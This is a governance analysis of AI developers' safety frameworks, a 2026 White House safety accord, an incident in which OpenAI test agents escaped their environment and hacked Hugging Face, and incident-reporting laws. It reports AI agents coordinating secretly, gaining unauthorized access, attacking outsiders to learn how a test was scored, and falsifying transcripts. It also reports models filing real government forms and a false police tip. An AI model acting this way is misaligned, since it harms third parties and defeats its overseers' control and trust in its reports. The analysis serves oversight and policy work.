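Most large AI developers have published a safety framework, a policy on how they identify and manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from practice in other high-risk industries, such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

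They also calculated what a company would score if, on each criterion, it adopted the best practice any of the 12 had committed to. The table compares that score with the median.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from adopting every company's best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analyzing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

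Board oversight is one of six topics in the governance score, along with decision-making, advice and challenge, audit, risk culture and transparency. The gap between the median and the best available practice was largest for governance. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can copy governance practices from other industries, while some methods for analyzing AI risks do not exist yet. A board can therefore improve its oversight without waiting for new research.

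The companies scored worst on some of the roles that would give a board information. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero. Anthropic scored 75%, and G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25% for mentioning a similar role without describing it in detail. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, in which employees outside the safety teams check whether those teams' controls work. Without internal auditors, a director who doubts a safety team's report has to ask the same team again or hire someone from outside the company.

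Many of the promises were also hard to enforce. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and did not make clear who would make the final decision. Such wording makes it hard for directors to argue that managers broke a promise. Some companies had weakened their commitments when they revised their frameworks, without clearly explaining why.

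A low score doesn't prove that a company's board is ineffective. Stelling and colleagues note that they scored written commitments, which may differ from what companies do, and that the scoring involved some judgment. A framework may also omit powers set out in another document. For example, the California memorandum gives OpenAI's committee its power to halt releases, so someone who read only OpenAI's framework could underestimate the committee's power. But employees and outsiders can't easily tell when a company departs from an unwritten practice.

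### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a voluntary agreement, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. According to the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), each company agreed to four layers of checks:

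- controls that monitor models' capabilities and behavior during training and use, including whether they break into other systems
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work and that someone fixes any problems
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls separately
- a committee of independent directors that oversees the whole arrangement and receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors

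The fourth layer could reduce directors' dependence on management, because auditors would report to the committee themselves and directors could question them.

The accord originally had no dates. On December 3 the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, as Stan reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026):

| Deadline | What each company will do |
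|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Set up the internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls, and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance |

The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. METR's study of AI research at Anthropic took eleven weeks, and an audit of similar length that began on December 31 would end in mid-March. The directors would therefore probably meet before receiving the auditor's findings, possibly on the day the new standards took effect. They could still use the meeting to agree on what the auditor will examine, arrange to speak to the auditor without managers present, and set a date to discuss the results. The published deadlines include only one board meeting, so each company will have to decide how often its committee meets after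 that.

### Who counts as an independent auditor

The accord doesn't define who may do the outside assessments or how independent they must be. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that two developers could both comply even if their assessments differed greatly in quality. One might hire the firm that helped design its controls, or agree on a scope so narrow that the assessment missed the main risks. Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their business ties to the developer, and reports that list what the assessors did not examine.

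Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assessments and could gain customers from stricter rules about who may do them. But anyone can check the criticism against the accord's wording, and a board can address much of it by asking who chose the auditor, who set the audit's scope and what other work the auditor does for the company.

The accord accepts either an auditor or an evaluator, and OpenAI and Anthropic already work with outside evaluators, so they might be able to meet the December deadline with their existing arrangements. But a group that spends six weeks examining how well a company detects deception has not assessed all of the company's controls. Directors should know which controls no outsider has examined.

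### The lack of enforcement

According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the administration announced no way to enforce the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

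Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the agreement a start and said the companies would do more. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute considers it a positive step in many ways but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. The most practical argument for the agreement is that a federal law isn't close. Trump opposes one, and House Speaker Mike Johnson has said that technical progress made earlier congressional proposals obsolete.

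The December deadlines make the accord somewhat easier to check. Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), says the meeting that set them "adds heft to the agreement". From January 1, a journalist or legislator can ask each of the six companies who its auditor is, and a refusal to answer would be informative. It will be much harder to find out whether a company ignored its auditor's findings, because the companies have not promised to publish them. The deadlines also don't include any test of whether someone can stop a model.

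State law may offer limited enforcement. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine large frontier developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own published safety frameworks, although what counts as a violation is not yet clear. If a company wrote the accord's four layers into its framework, with dates and without phrases like "as appropriate", California might be able to fine it for breaking those commitments, which the White House can't enforce.

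## The July 2026 OpenAI agent incident

In July 2026, AI agents in one of OpenAI's internal tests left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and datasets. Some OpenAI employees had seen warning signs more than six weeks earlier. The leaders who handled a related incident in early July did not know about those signs, and OpenAI's published accounts don't give the date its Safety and Security Committee first heard of them.

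### Who knew, and when

Most of the dates below come from the *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

| Date | Event | Who knew, on the public record | Not public |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent in training leaves the first message on what becomes an unauthorized message board | No one | Whether any employee noticed |
| About May 26 | Agents get onto the internet without permission | An internal team, which also sees message board activity | Whether the team told any executive |
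| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff trace it to agents in a hacking test | On-call staff, who advise that the test can continue | Whether any executive heard about this advice |
| July 5 | After an outage, staff find that agents have gained administrator access to an internal software service | Security staff and the leaders of incident response | Whether the chief executive or the safety committee heard |
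| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face | No one at OpenAI | When Hugging Face first noticed |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces a break-in | The public | When Hugging Face told law enforcement |
| July 19 | A security alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests | Security staff | When executives heard |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in and tells Hugging Face | Hugging Face and, apparently, OpenAI's executives | When the safety committee heard |
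| July 21 | OpenAI announces its agents' role | The public | Whether OpenAI had told any government agency |
| July 24 | OpenAI says the safety committee is overseeing its review | The safety committee | How long the committee had known |
| August 26 | OpenAI and outside investigators publish their reports | The public, which gets a detailed timeline | The agents' full logs |

By the end of June, two groups of employees had found the message board, but the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the board or what it meant. On July 6, OpenAI told the software's maker about a security flaw. It resumed the tests on July 7, and the agents were back on the internet on July 8.

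On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. It did not yet know that its agents were responsible.

Some early accounts of the incident were inaccurate. Fortune (2026) reported from OpenAI's August 5 talk at the Black Hat security conference that the company had discovered the agents' messages in early July and shut the operation down. Three weeks later, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explained that staff had erased the message board only as a side effect of rebuilding the software service. Fortune may have misunderstood the talk, but a director who relied on its account would have thought staff understood the problem much sooner than they did. Staff had also reported by July 23 that they had shut down all work with the family of models mainly responsible, but on July 29 they found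 another version still running.

The earliest public sign of the safety committee's involvement is a statement OpenAI gave to Fortune (2026) on July 24. In September, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI when the committee had learned of the breaches and whether anyone had rejected its recommendations. The senator's letter also cited outside researchers who suspected that OpenAI had known by June that agents were misusing a German website.

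It is also unclear when OpenAI told the authorities. Hugging Face had told law enforcement about the break-in, but The National (2026) reported on July 23 that it could not establish whether OpenAI had told any federal agency. The FBI declined to comment.

Legislators learned little more than the public did. On August 10, the Office of Representative Casar sent OpenAI a letter asking about the incident. OpenAI replied on August 31 by pointing to its published reports and its Black Hat talk. In a second letter, the office called this insufficient because OpenAI had not released the logs. State attorneys general had more legal force behind their requests. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in late August, and others asked it to preserve internal documents, according to *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026).

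### The delays compared with review intervals

The next table gives the chance that a scheduled meeting would have fallen within each stage of the incident, assuming the stage was equally likely to begin at any point between two meetings. For a stage lasting *n* days and meetings *T* days apart, that chance is *n*/*T*, capped at 100%.

| Stage | Days | Monthly review | Quarterly review |
|---|---|---|---|
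| Staff see early signs (about May 26) to the break-in (July 11) | 46 | 100% | 51% |
| On-call staff let the test continue (June 27) to the break-in | 14 | 47% | 16% |
| Security incident opened (July 5) to the break-in | 6 | 20% | 7% |
| Break-in to OpenAI's alert (July 19) | 8 | 27% | 9% |
| Alert to public announcement (July 21) | 2 | 7% | 2% |
| Announcement to full report (August 26) | 36 | 100% | 40% |

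A committee that met monthly would have had at least one meeting between the early signs and the break-in, and one that met quarterly would have had about an even chance of a meeting in that time. But the committee would have learned of the signs only if someone had included them in its briefing. If the signs didn't reach the leaders of incident response, they probably wouldn't have reached the committee either, however often it met.

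Neither schedule was much use once the break-in began. The agents did most of the damage to Hugging Face in three days, and OpenAI itself took eight days to get the alert that led it to discover the break-in.

If the committee first heard about the problem on July 24, the detection delay was 73 days, counting from the first message on May 12. A quarterly board would take 45 days on average if it caught every problem at the first meeting after it began. The committee may have known earlier than July 24.

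### Warnings from employees

Months before the incident, two employees emailed top executives, worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The New York Times saw the messages and described them in a story that Business Standard republished as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). Executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees said the company added no security measures.

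OpenAI's own findings support the employees' concern. Before the incident, the company had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but it did not run them on the tests that led to the break-in. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

Acting on the emails might not have prevented the break-in. The published accounts don't establish whether the employees were writing about the same tests, or which measures they wanted. Executives at a large company also receive many warnings, and the correct ones are easier to recognize afterward.

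OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns. He accepted that it needed to improve faster and said it had slowed some AI development. His reply appears in *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Times story. According to employees quoted in the summary, president Greg Brockman and chief information security officer Dane Stuckey made most day-to-day security decisions, and Sam Altman was not closely involved. If so, a safety committee that relied on Altman for its briefings would have heard about security problems secondhand.

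The employees had raised their concern with people who were also responsible for meeting a release schedule. With a direct route to the safety committee, the employees could have raised it with someone who did not have that responsibility. Whether the committee saw the emails is not public.

### The October dismissals

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on its investigation of the incident, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact at the company. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a program manager.

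OpenAI said the three dismissed employees had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it had found a pattern of misconduct. The company did not give details or link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

The three published a joint letter on October 8 denying that they had leaked concerns to a news site about OpenAI's ability to monitor its Astra model, or done anything wrong in their dealings with METR. Korbak said managers had told him in person, but not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI had accused her of reading an executive's email. She said the company had given her access to it for recruiting and had not acted on her request to remove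 the access once she no longer needed it.

The former employees told NPR that OpenAI was punishing them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). They also feared that the company would use the dismissals to justify limiting outside evaluators' access. OpenAI repeatedly denied retaliating against them and said it had not abandoned its safety commitment.

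Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the evidence. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting confidential information, and employees' privacy may limit what it can publish, but neither prevents the safety committee from reading the files and interviewing the three dismissed employees. If the committee found the dismissals justified, it could say so, which might reassure employees who are unsure what they can safely tell an evaluator. The letter described current staff as "afraid to speak". The committee depends on staff for warnings, so it has reason to worry about that even if the company had good grounds for the dismissals.

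### What the outside investigation added

The three outside investigators were two METR employees and Redwood Research's chief scientist. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), came out the same day as OpenAI's own.

Roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored. Many recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their task but joined anyway to help other agents.

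OpenAI planned for the investigators to spend two days on its premises, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers and received about 1,300 unredacted transcripts of agents' work, along with about 1.2 million entries from the message board. They took no payment, but OpenAI let them use its GPT-5.6 Sol model for free to analyze the data.

They couldn't query the internal model behind most of the attack or search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask OpenAI for data. They did confirm, by tracing a sample of messages back to their authors, that the data covered most of the relevant activity.

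There was so much material that the investigators had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. They caught it making errors and taking the agents' side too readily, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts, apparently as experiments. Standing staff who read AI logs for a board could face the same problems, so access to original records does not guarantee a reliable account.

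OpenAI could redact non-public information from the report. The investigators said that nothing important to their conclusions was missing, apart from redactions they noted in the text.

OpenAI also set the dates and agreed with the investigators on seven questions, one of which it had added. The investigation nominally began on June 26, but nearly all the data came from July 7 to 13. Wijk and colleagues therefore did not examine the first messages in May or the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The agreed scope excluded the company's safeguards, its internal investigation and its plans to prevent another incident. None of the seven questions covered which employees had known about the early signs or whom they had told.

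The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had not agreed to check its claims, so the public account of how information moved inside the company comes mostly from OpenAI. Independent evidence about the agents is fairly strong for one week in July. To examine the delay, a safety committee would need a separate inquiry with access to emails, alert records and the people who decided on June 27 that the test could continue.

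### OpenAI's changes to escalation and response

OpenAI acknowledged that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings had contributed to the incident. Some of the changes it announced in August were already in place, but others were still in development:

- **Escalation triggers:** A list of behaviors that staff must report to more senior people, graded by severity. It will include attempts to get around security boundaries and unauthorized coordination between agents.
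- **Responsibility:** Clearer rules on which teams must respond, who can stop a test, who decides whether to notify affected outsiders, and who can approve a restart.
- **Monitoring:** Monitors now have to cover all training by trial and error, and all tests, in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools.
- **Alerts:** The company aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour.
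- **Pausing:** If staff can't establish within 30 minutes of such a page that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.
- **Shutdown tools:** Staff will be able to stop particular kinds of tests across the whole company. OpenAI is also working on stopping tests automatically if nobody answers an alert.

The pause rule would probably have saved several hours on July 19, when staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the first alert. Better monitoring could have saved more time. If it had alerted staff a day before the break-in, OpenAI would have learned of the problem roughly nine days sooner. But that estimate relies on hindsight, and agents that misbehaved in a new way might be harder to catch.

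The escalation triggers would have helped most with the early signs. If they had applied in late May, the internal team would have had to report the agents' unauthorized messages roughly six weeks before the break-in. If it had been clearer who had authority over restarts, someone might also have asked, before July 7, whether staff understood why the agents had taken over the software service.

### Getting the news to the safety committee

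None of the published changes sets a deadline for telling the safety committee about an incident. The changes would get information to researchers, security staff and executives sooner. The committee might then hear sooner, but only if an executive chose to tell it. The technical report describes the committee as providing independent oversight but does not specify which incidents it must be told about.

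OpenAI could fix this by adding the committee to its escalation rules. For example, the rules could require OpenAI to notify the committee's chair of the most serious incidents within 24 hours, the target Boeing set for its own board. If the July 5 incident had qualified, the chair would have known by July 6, at least a day before the tests resumed and 18 days before the first public sign of the committee's involvement. A notice about the late May signs could have reached the chair 40 days before that July 6 notice.

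The committee's power to halt releases would not have applied, because OpenAI never meant to release the model mainly responsible. But the chair could have asked for an explanation before the tests restarted, or the committee could have required stricter procedures for internal tests.

Even an early notice might have looked routine, because on July 5 the incident response leaders thought they were dealing with a compromised software service. It would have been more useful if it had also listed related alerts from the previous two months and what staff still could not explain. Someone preparing that list would have had a good chance of finding the June 27 alert, and with it the message board.

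## Incident reporting laws for frontier AI

OpenAI's rules set no deadline for telling its safety committee about an incident, but some governments set deadlines for developers to report incidents to them. California and the European Union already require developers of the most advanced AI models to report certain incidents, and New York will do so from January 1, 2027. OpenAI notified EU authorities about the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, but California officials said it fell below their state's reporting threshold.

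### What each law requires

California's rules are in the state legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53. New York's are in the State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley. The EU's AI Act sets a general duty to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and its Code of Practice adds specific deadlines. Developers can sign the code to help show that they comply with the Act, and OpenAI has done so.

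| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act and Code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2, 2025 |
| Who must report | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations |
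| What counts | Loss of control, or theft of or tampering with model weights, that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer | The same | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights law; under the Code, serious cybersecurity breaches |
| When the clock starts | When the developer discovers the incident | When the developer determines that an incident occurred, or has enough facts to reasonably believe so | When the developer learns that its model was involved |
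| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm |
| Who receives the report | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

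Both state laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The developer must then report it to an appropriate authority for the emergency, such as the police.

New York's wording about reasonable belief makes it harder for a company to delay a report by delaying its formal conclusion. California's law refers only to "discovering" an incident, which leaves more room to argue about when a suspicion became a discovery.

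The penalties differ far more than the deadlines. The two states can fine only developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. A company with $20 billion in revenue could be fined up to $600 million in the EU, but no more than $1 million for a single violation in California.

Earlier drafts of the California and New York laws were tougher. California lawmakers limited a duty to report hacking to cases of physical harm and cut the largest fines from $10 million to $1 million, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line*. New York's original bill covered events with only the potential for serious harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat offenders. The final version uses California's definition of an incident almost word for word. Illinois has since passed a frontier AI law that also covers incident reporting, according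 to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### Quarterly summaries of internal use

California and New York also require large developers to report even if nothing has gone wrong. Developers must send a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. A developer in California can choose another reasonable schedule and inform the state in writing, but in New York the office has to agree to the change.

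The two duties can make up for each other's weaknesses. An incident report can arrive between quarterly summaries, while a summary can describe a gradual increase in risk that never produces a reportable incident. A regulator who reads both can check one against the other. Suppose a developer states in its June summary that its agents can't reach the internet during tests, then files an incident report in July showing that they had been doing so since May. The regulator would know to ask who wrote the summary and what they had checked. A materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk can itself lead to a fine, unless the developer made it in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

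The summaries cover "any assessment", so a developer that assessed nothing in a quarter may have nothing to send. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* points out that the states get summaries of risk but not the test data behind them. Neither law specifies which changes to a model require an update before the next summary is due, so a developer could give an internal model much wider access in the first week of a quarter and not report it for nearly three months.

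A company's summary can omit early signs of an incident if the people writing it don't know about them. If OpenAI reported by calendar quarter, the unauthorized internet access in late May and the alert on June 27 would both have fallen in the period covered by its April to June summary. But the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about these earlier signs, so the people preparing a summary for the state might not have known either.

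### Why the break-in fell below California's threshold

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the OpenAI incident "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The wording of SB 53 makes it fairly clear why.

Under SB 53, losing control of a model or having its weights stolen counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI lost control of its agents, but they injured nobody.

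Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts. Under the law, such risks include a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and a model evading its developer's control. The actions of OpenAI's agents fit that description well, but the risk must be of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The break-in caused nothing on that scale.

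The closest match is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception doesn't have to hurt anyone, but it must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and show "materially increased catastrophic risk". OpenAI was testing whether the agents could hack, not whether they would deceive the company, so the exception for evaluations arguably didn't apply. The agents had also falsified parts of some transcripts, although this became public only after Snow spoke.

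The developer is the first to judge whether the falsified transcripts showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A spokesperson for the emergency office later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

The event would probably not have been reportable under the RAISE Act either, if the Act had been in force, because its definition is nearly identical. The Act's shorter reporting deadline applies only to events that meet that definition.

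The EU's Code of Practice covers hacking even if no one is physically injured. Its five-day deadline applies to serious cybersecurity breaches, which explicitly include cyberattacks, and developers must report if they have good reason to suspect that their model was involved. The duty applies throughout a model's life, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, so it didn't matter that OpenAI had not released the main model involved. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), a policy brief from an AI governance research group, confirms that OpenAI notified EU authorities. That doesn't prove OpenAI was required to, since companies may notify a regulator just to be safe.

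### When a report would have been due

The deadlines would have mattered if the definitions had covered OpenAI's earlier problems. The next table applies each law's deadline to four dates on which OpenAI's staff learned something important. For the EU, it uses the five-day limit for cybersecurity breaches.

| What staff learned | New York (72 hours) | EU (5 days) | California (15 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
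| Agents had reached the internet without permission (about May 26) | May 29 | May 31 | June 10 |
| A monitoring alert came from agents in a hacking test (June 27) | June 30 | July 2 | July 12 |
| Agents had taken over an internal software service (July 5) | July 8 | July 10 | July 20 |
| OpenAI's agents were behind the break-in (July 20) | July 23 | July 25 | August 4 |

OpenAI's agents began breaking into Hugging Face on July 11. A report about the late May signs would have been due at least a month earlier under all three deadlines. Reports about the June 27 alert and the July 5 takeover would have been due before the break-in under New York's and the EU's deadlines, but after it under California's. Counting from when OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in, even the shortest deadline fell after the company's public announcement on July 21.

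An early report to a regulator would have required OpenAI to write down what had happened and why it thought the tests could continue. That might have led someone to connect the separate warnings, even if the regulator understood the events no better than OpenAI's staff did.

OpenAI has asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The proposed definition of an incident is "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. This would cover the attack on Hugging Face, and the word "could" might extend it to some failed attacks. It would probably not cover the message board or the takeover of OpenAI's own software service, the events that could have given a regulator early warning.

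State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. SB 1047 would also have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, so nobody can test Wiener's claim.

### Finding out what developers don't report

A regulator can punish a developer for failing to report an incident only if it learns about the incident some other way. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* calls this problem circular, because regulators need information about internal models that only oversight could force companies to provide. California doesn't keep a register of the developers its law covers. New York will require large developers to file a statement every two years that lists their owners and contact details but not their internal models.

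California will have to rely on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions to catch violations of SB 53, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". GovAI found that the public had learned about recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, AI companies and the companies that AI agents had broken into, and that none had come to light through reporting laws.

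California's law protects employees who work on the risk of critical incidents. Developers may not punish them for reporting serious dangers to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. New York's law has no equivalent protection, as Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes.

SB 53 also gives a board one source of information that managers can't legally withhold. Large developers must let certain employees raise concerns anonymously, and must share the concerns and the company's responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. An exception keeps a complaint from any officer or director accused in it. To use this channel, an employee must believe in good faith that the company has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The OpenAI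 employees who emailed executives about poor monitoring might not have thought their concern met that standard.

At OpenAI, even a qualifying complaint might not reach everyone who needs to see it. The law refers to directors of the developer, but the safety committee's chair sits only on the foundation's board. Directors who serve on both boards could pass the complaint on, but a written rule requiring them to do so would be more reliable.

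### Investigators and staff

None of the three sets of rules requires an independent investigation after an incident. The outside investigation of the July incident was voluntary, and its agreed scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards and response. GovAI recommends requiring independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses (events that could have caused harm but didn't). Its proposal would also specify which data developers must preserve, and require them to fix the failures and share what they learn with other companies.

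GovAI recommends better ways to trace an agent to its developer, which would have helped in July. OpenAI took four days after Hugging Face's announcement to work out that its own agents were responsible. If Hugging Face could have traced the agents itself, it might have contacted OpenAI days earlier.

In September 2026, California enacted laws that set criteria for organizations that verify AI systems and create a register of AI auditors by 2029 (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026). The laws regulate who may conduct certain audits, but SB 53 itself doesn't require developers to be audited. Newsom also ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026).

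SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review every incident report a developer files, but it creates no new unit to do this and no fee to fund one. The office usually prepares for disasters such as earthquakes and wildfires. New York's law creates a specialized office and charges large developers for its costs, which should make it easier to hire people who understand the reports, though the office could still struggle to match developers' salaries.

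*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, defends the basic design of SB 53. Companies hold most of the technical knowledge, so the law lets them design their own safety practices and gives the government some means of checking the results. The report argues that this approach produces evidence for better rules later, while early, detailed rules could lock in mistakes. But it concludes that California must ensure developers report enough about serious incidents and must strengthen its own ability to assess AI systems. If the state receives little information about incidents, the law can't produce much of the evidence that is meant to justify it.

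Legislators will normally get much less detail than the regulators. California's emergency office must send them a yearly report starting in January 2027, and New York's office must do the same starting in January 2028. These reports combine the incidents and leave out the companies' names. Both offices may forward individual reports sooner but don't have to. A legislative committee that wants to know about a serious incident within days would need a standing agreement with the office, like the Casey Accords between the CIA and the Senate.

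### Anthropic's disclosures and the federal process

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed several cases in which its models had taken actions nobody had asked for. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two of them. In one, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website. It filed 20 incomplete applications in May and August, none of which the department processed. In the other, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October.

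SB 53 probably would not have required a report of either case, since neither caused any injury. The police tip also shows the limits of a deadline that starts at discovery. Anthropic took about two months to notice the tip and then roughly a week or two to tell the police. A 72-hour deadline would have shortened only the second delay.

The White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded that developers must disclose incidents immediately and act quickly to repair any harm. At its first formal meeting, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a process for reporting hacks, breaches and other incidents to the federal government. The next day, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published voluntary guidance on incidents during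 training and testing.

The guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions without instructions and compromises the measures that limit its task or keep humans in charge. The definition applies even if no one outside the company is affected, but not if an attacker caused the behavior, for example by hiding instructions in a web page. The guidance also covers near misses that created an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of a control incident, and gives developers channels for reporting both.

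Under this definition, OpenAI would probably have had something to report in late May, and almost certainly on July 5. The broadest definition in the United States is in voluntary guidance, while the laws that carry fines use much narrower ones. The country has no comprehensive AI law to back up the task force's demand for immediate disclosure, even though the demand sounds compulsory.

Boards can use the federal definition without waiting for Congress. Six companies promised committees of independent directors in the White House accord, and those committees could adopt the definition as their rule for what managers must tell them. The guidance also calls for tamper-resistant logs, a root-cause analysis and stronger controls before a system resumes operation. A committee could ask to see the analysis before agreeing to a restart.

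### The case against broader duties

A lower threshold might bring in more reports than an office could use. If developers filed 500 near-miss reports a year and each took an analyst two days to read and follow up, those reports alone would occupy more than four full-time analysts. A warning like the one from late May could then go unnoticed among hundreds of minor faults, much as the FAA's notices did in the papers of Boeing's safety committee. Requiring only short notices for near misses, with full reports on request, would reduce the work, but the office would still have to decide which notices to pursue.

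Different rules in different places also give companies more work while their engineers are still trying to contain an incident. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, similarly objected that California's audit laws could fragment regulation while national and international standards were still developing. Both state reporting laws partly address this problem. If the federal government adopts reporting rules that are at least as strict, each state's office can let developers follow those instead.

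Legal exposure may be the harder problem. Hoefer points out that a candid report would set out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, which is what a plaintiff or prosecutor would want to establish. State law exempts incident reports from public records requests, but it doesn't bar officials from using them against the company. Developers would have a reason to describe events vaguely. They might even monitor their models less, because the reporting deadline starts only when they discover an incident.

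GovAI proposes testing safe harbors, which would give companies some legal protection if they report early and honestly. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries. It also treats near misses as incidents and considers how voluntary reporting channels can work alongside mandatory ones.

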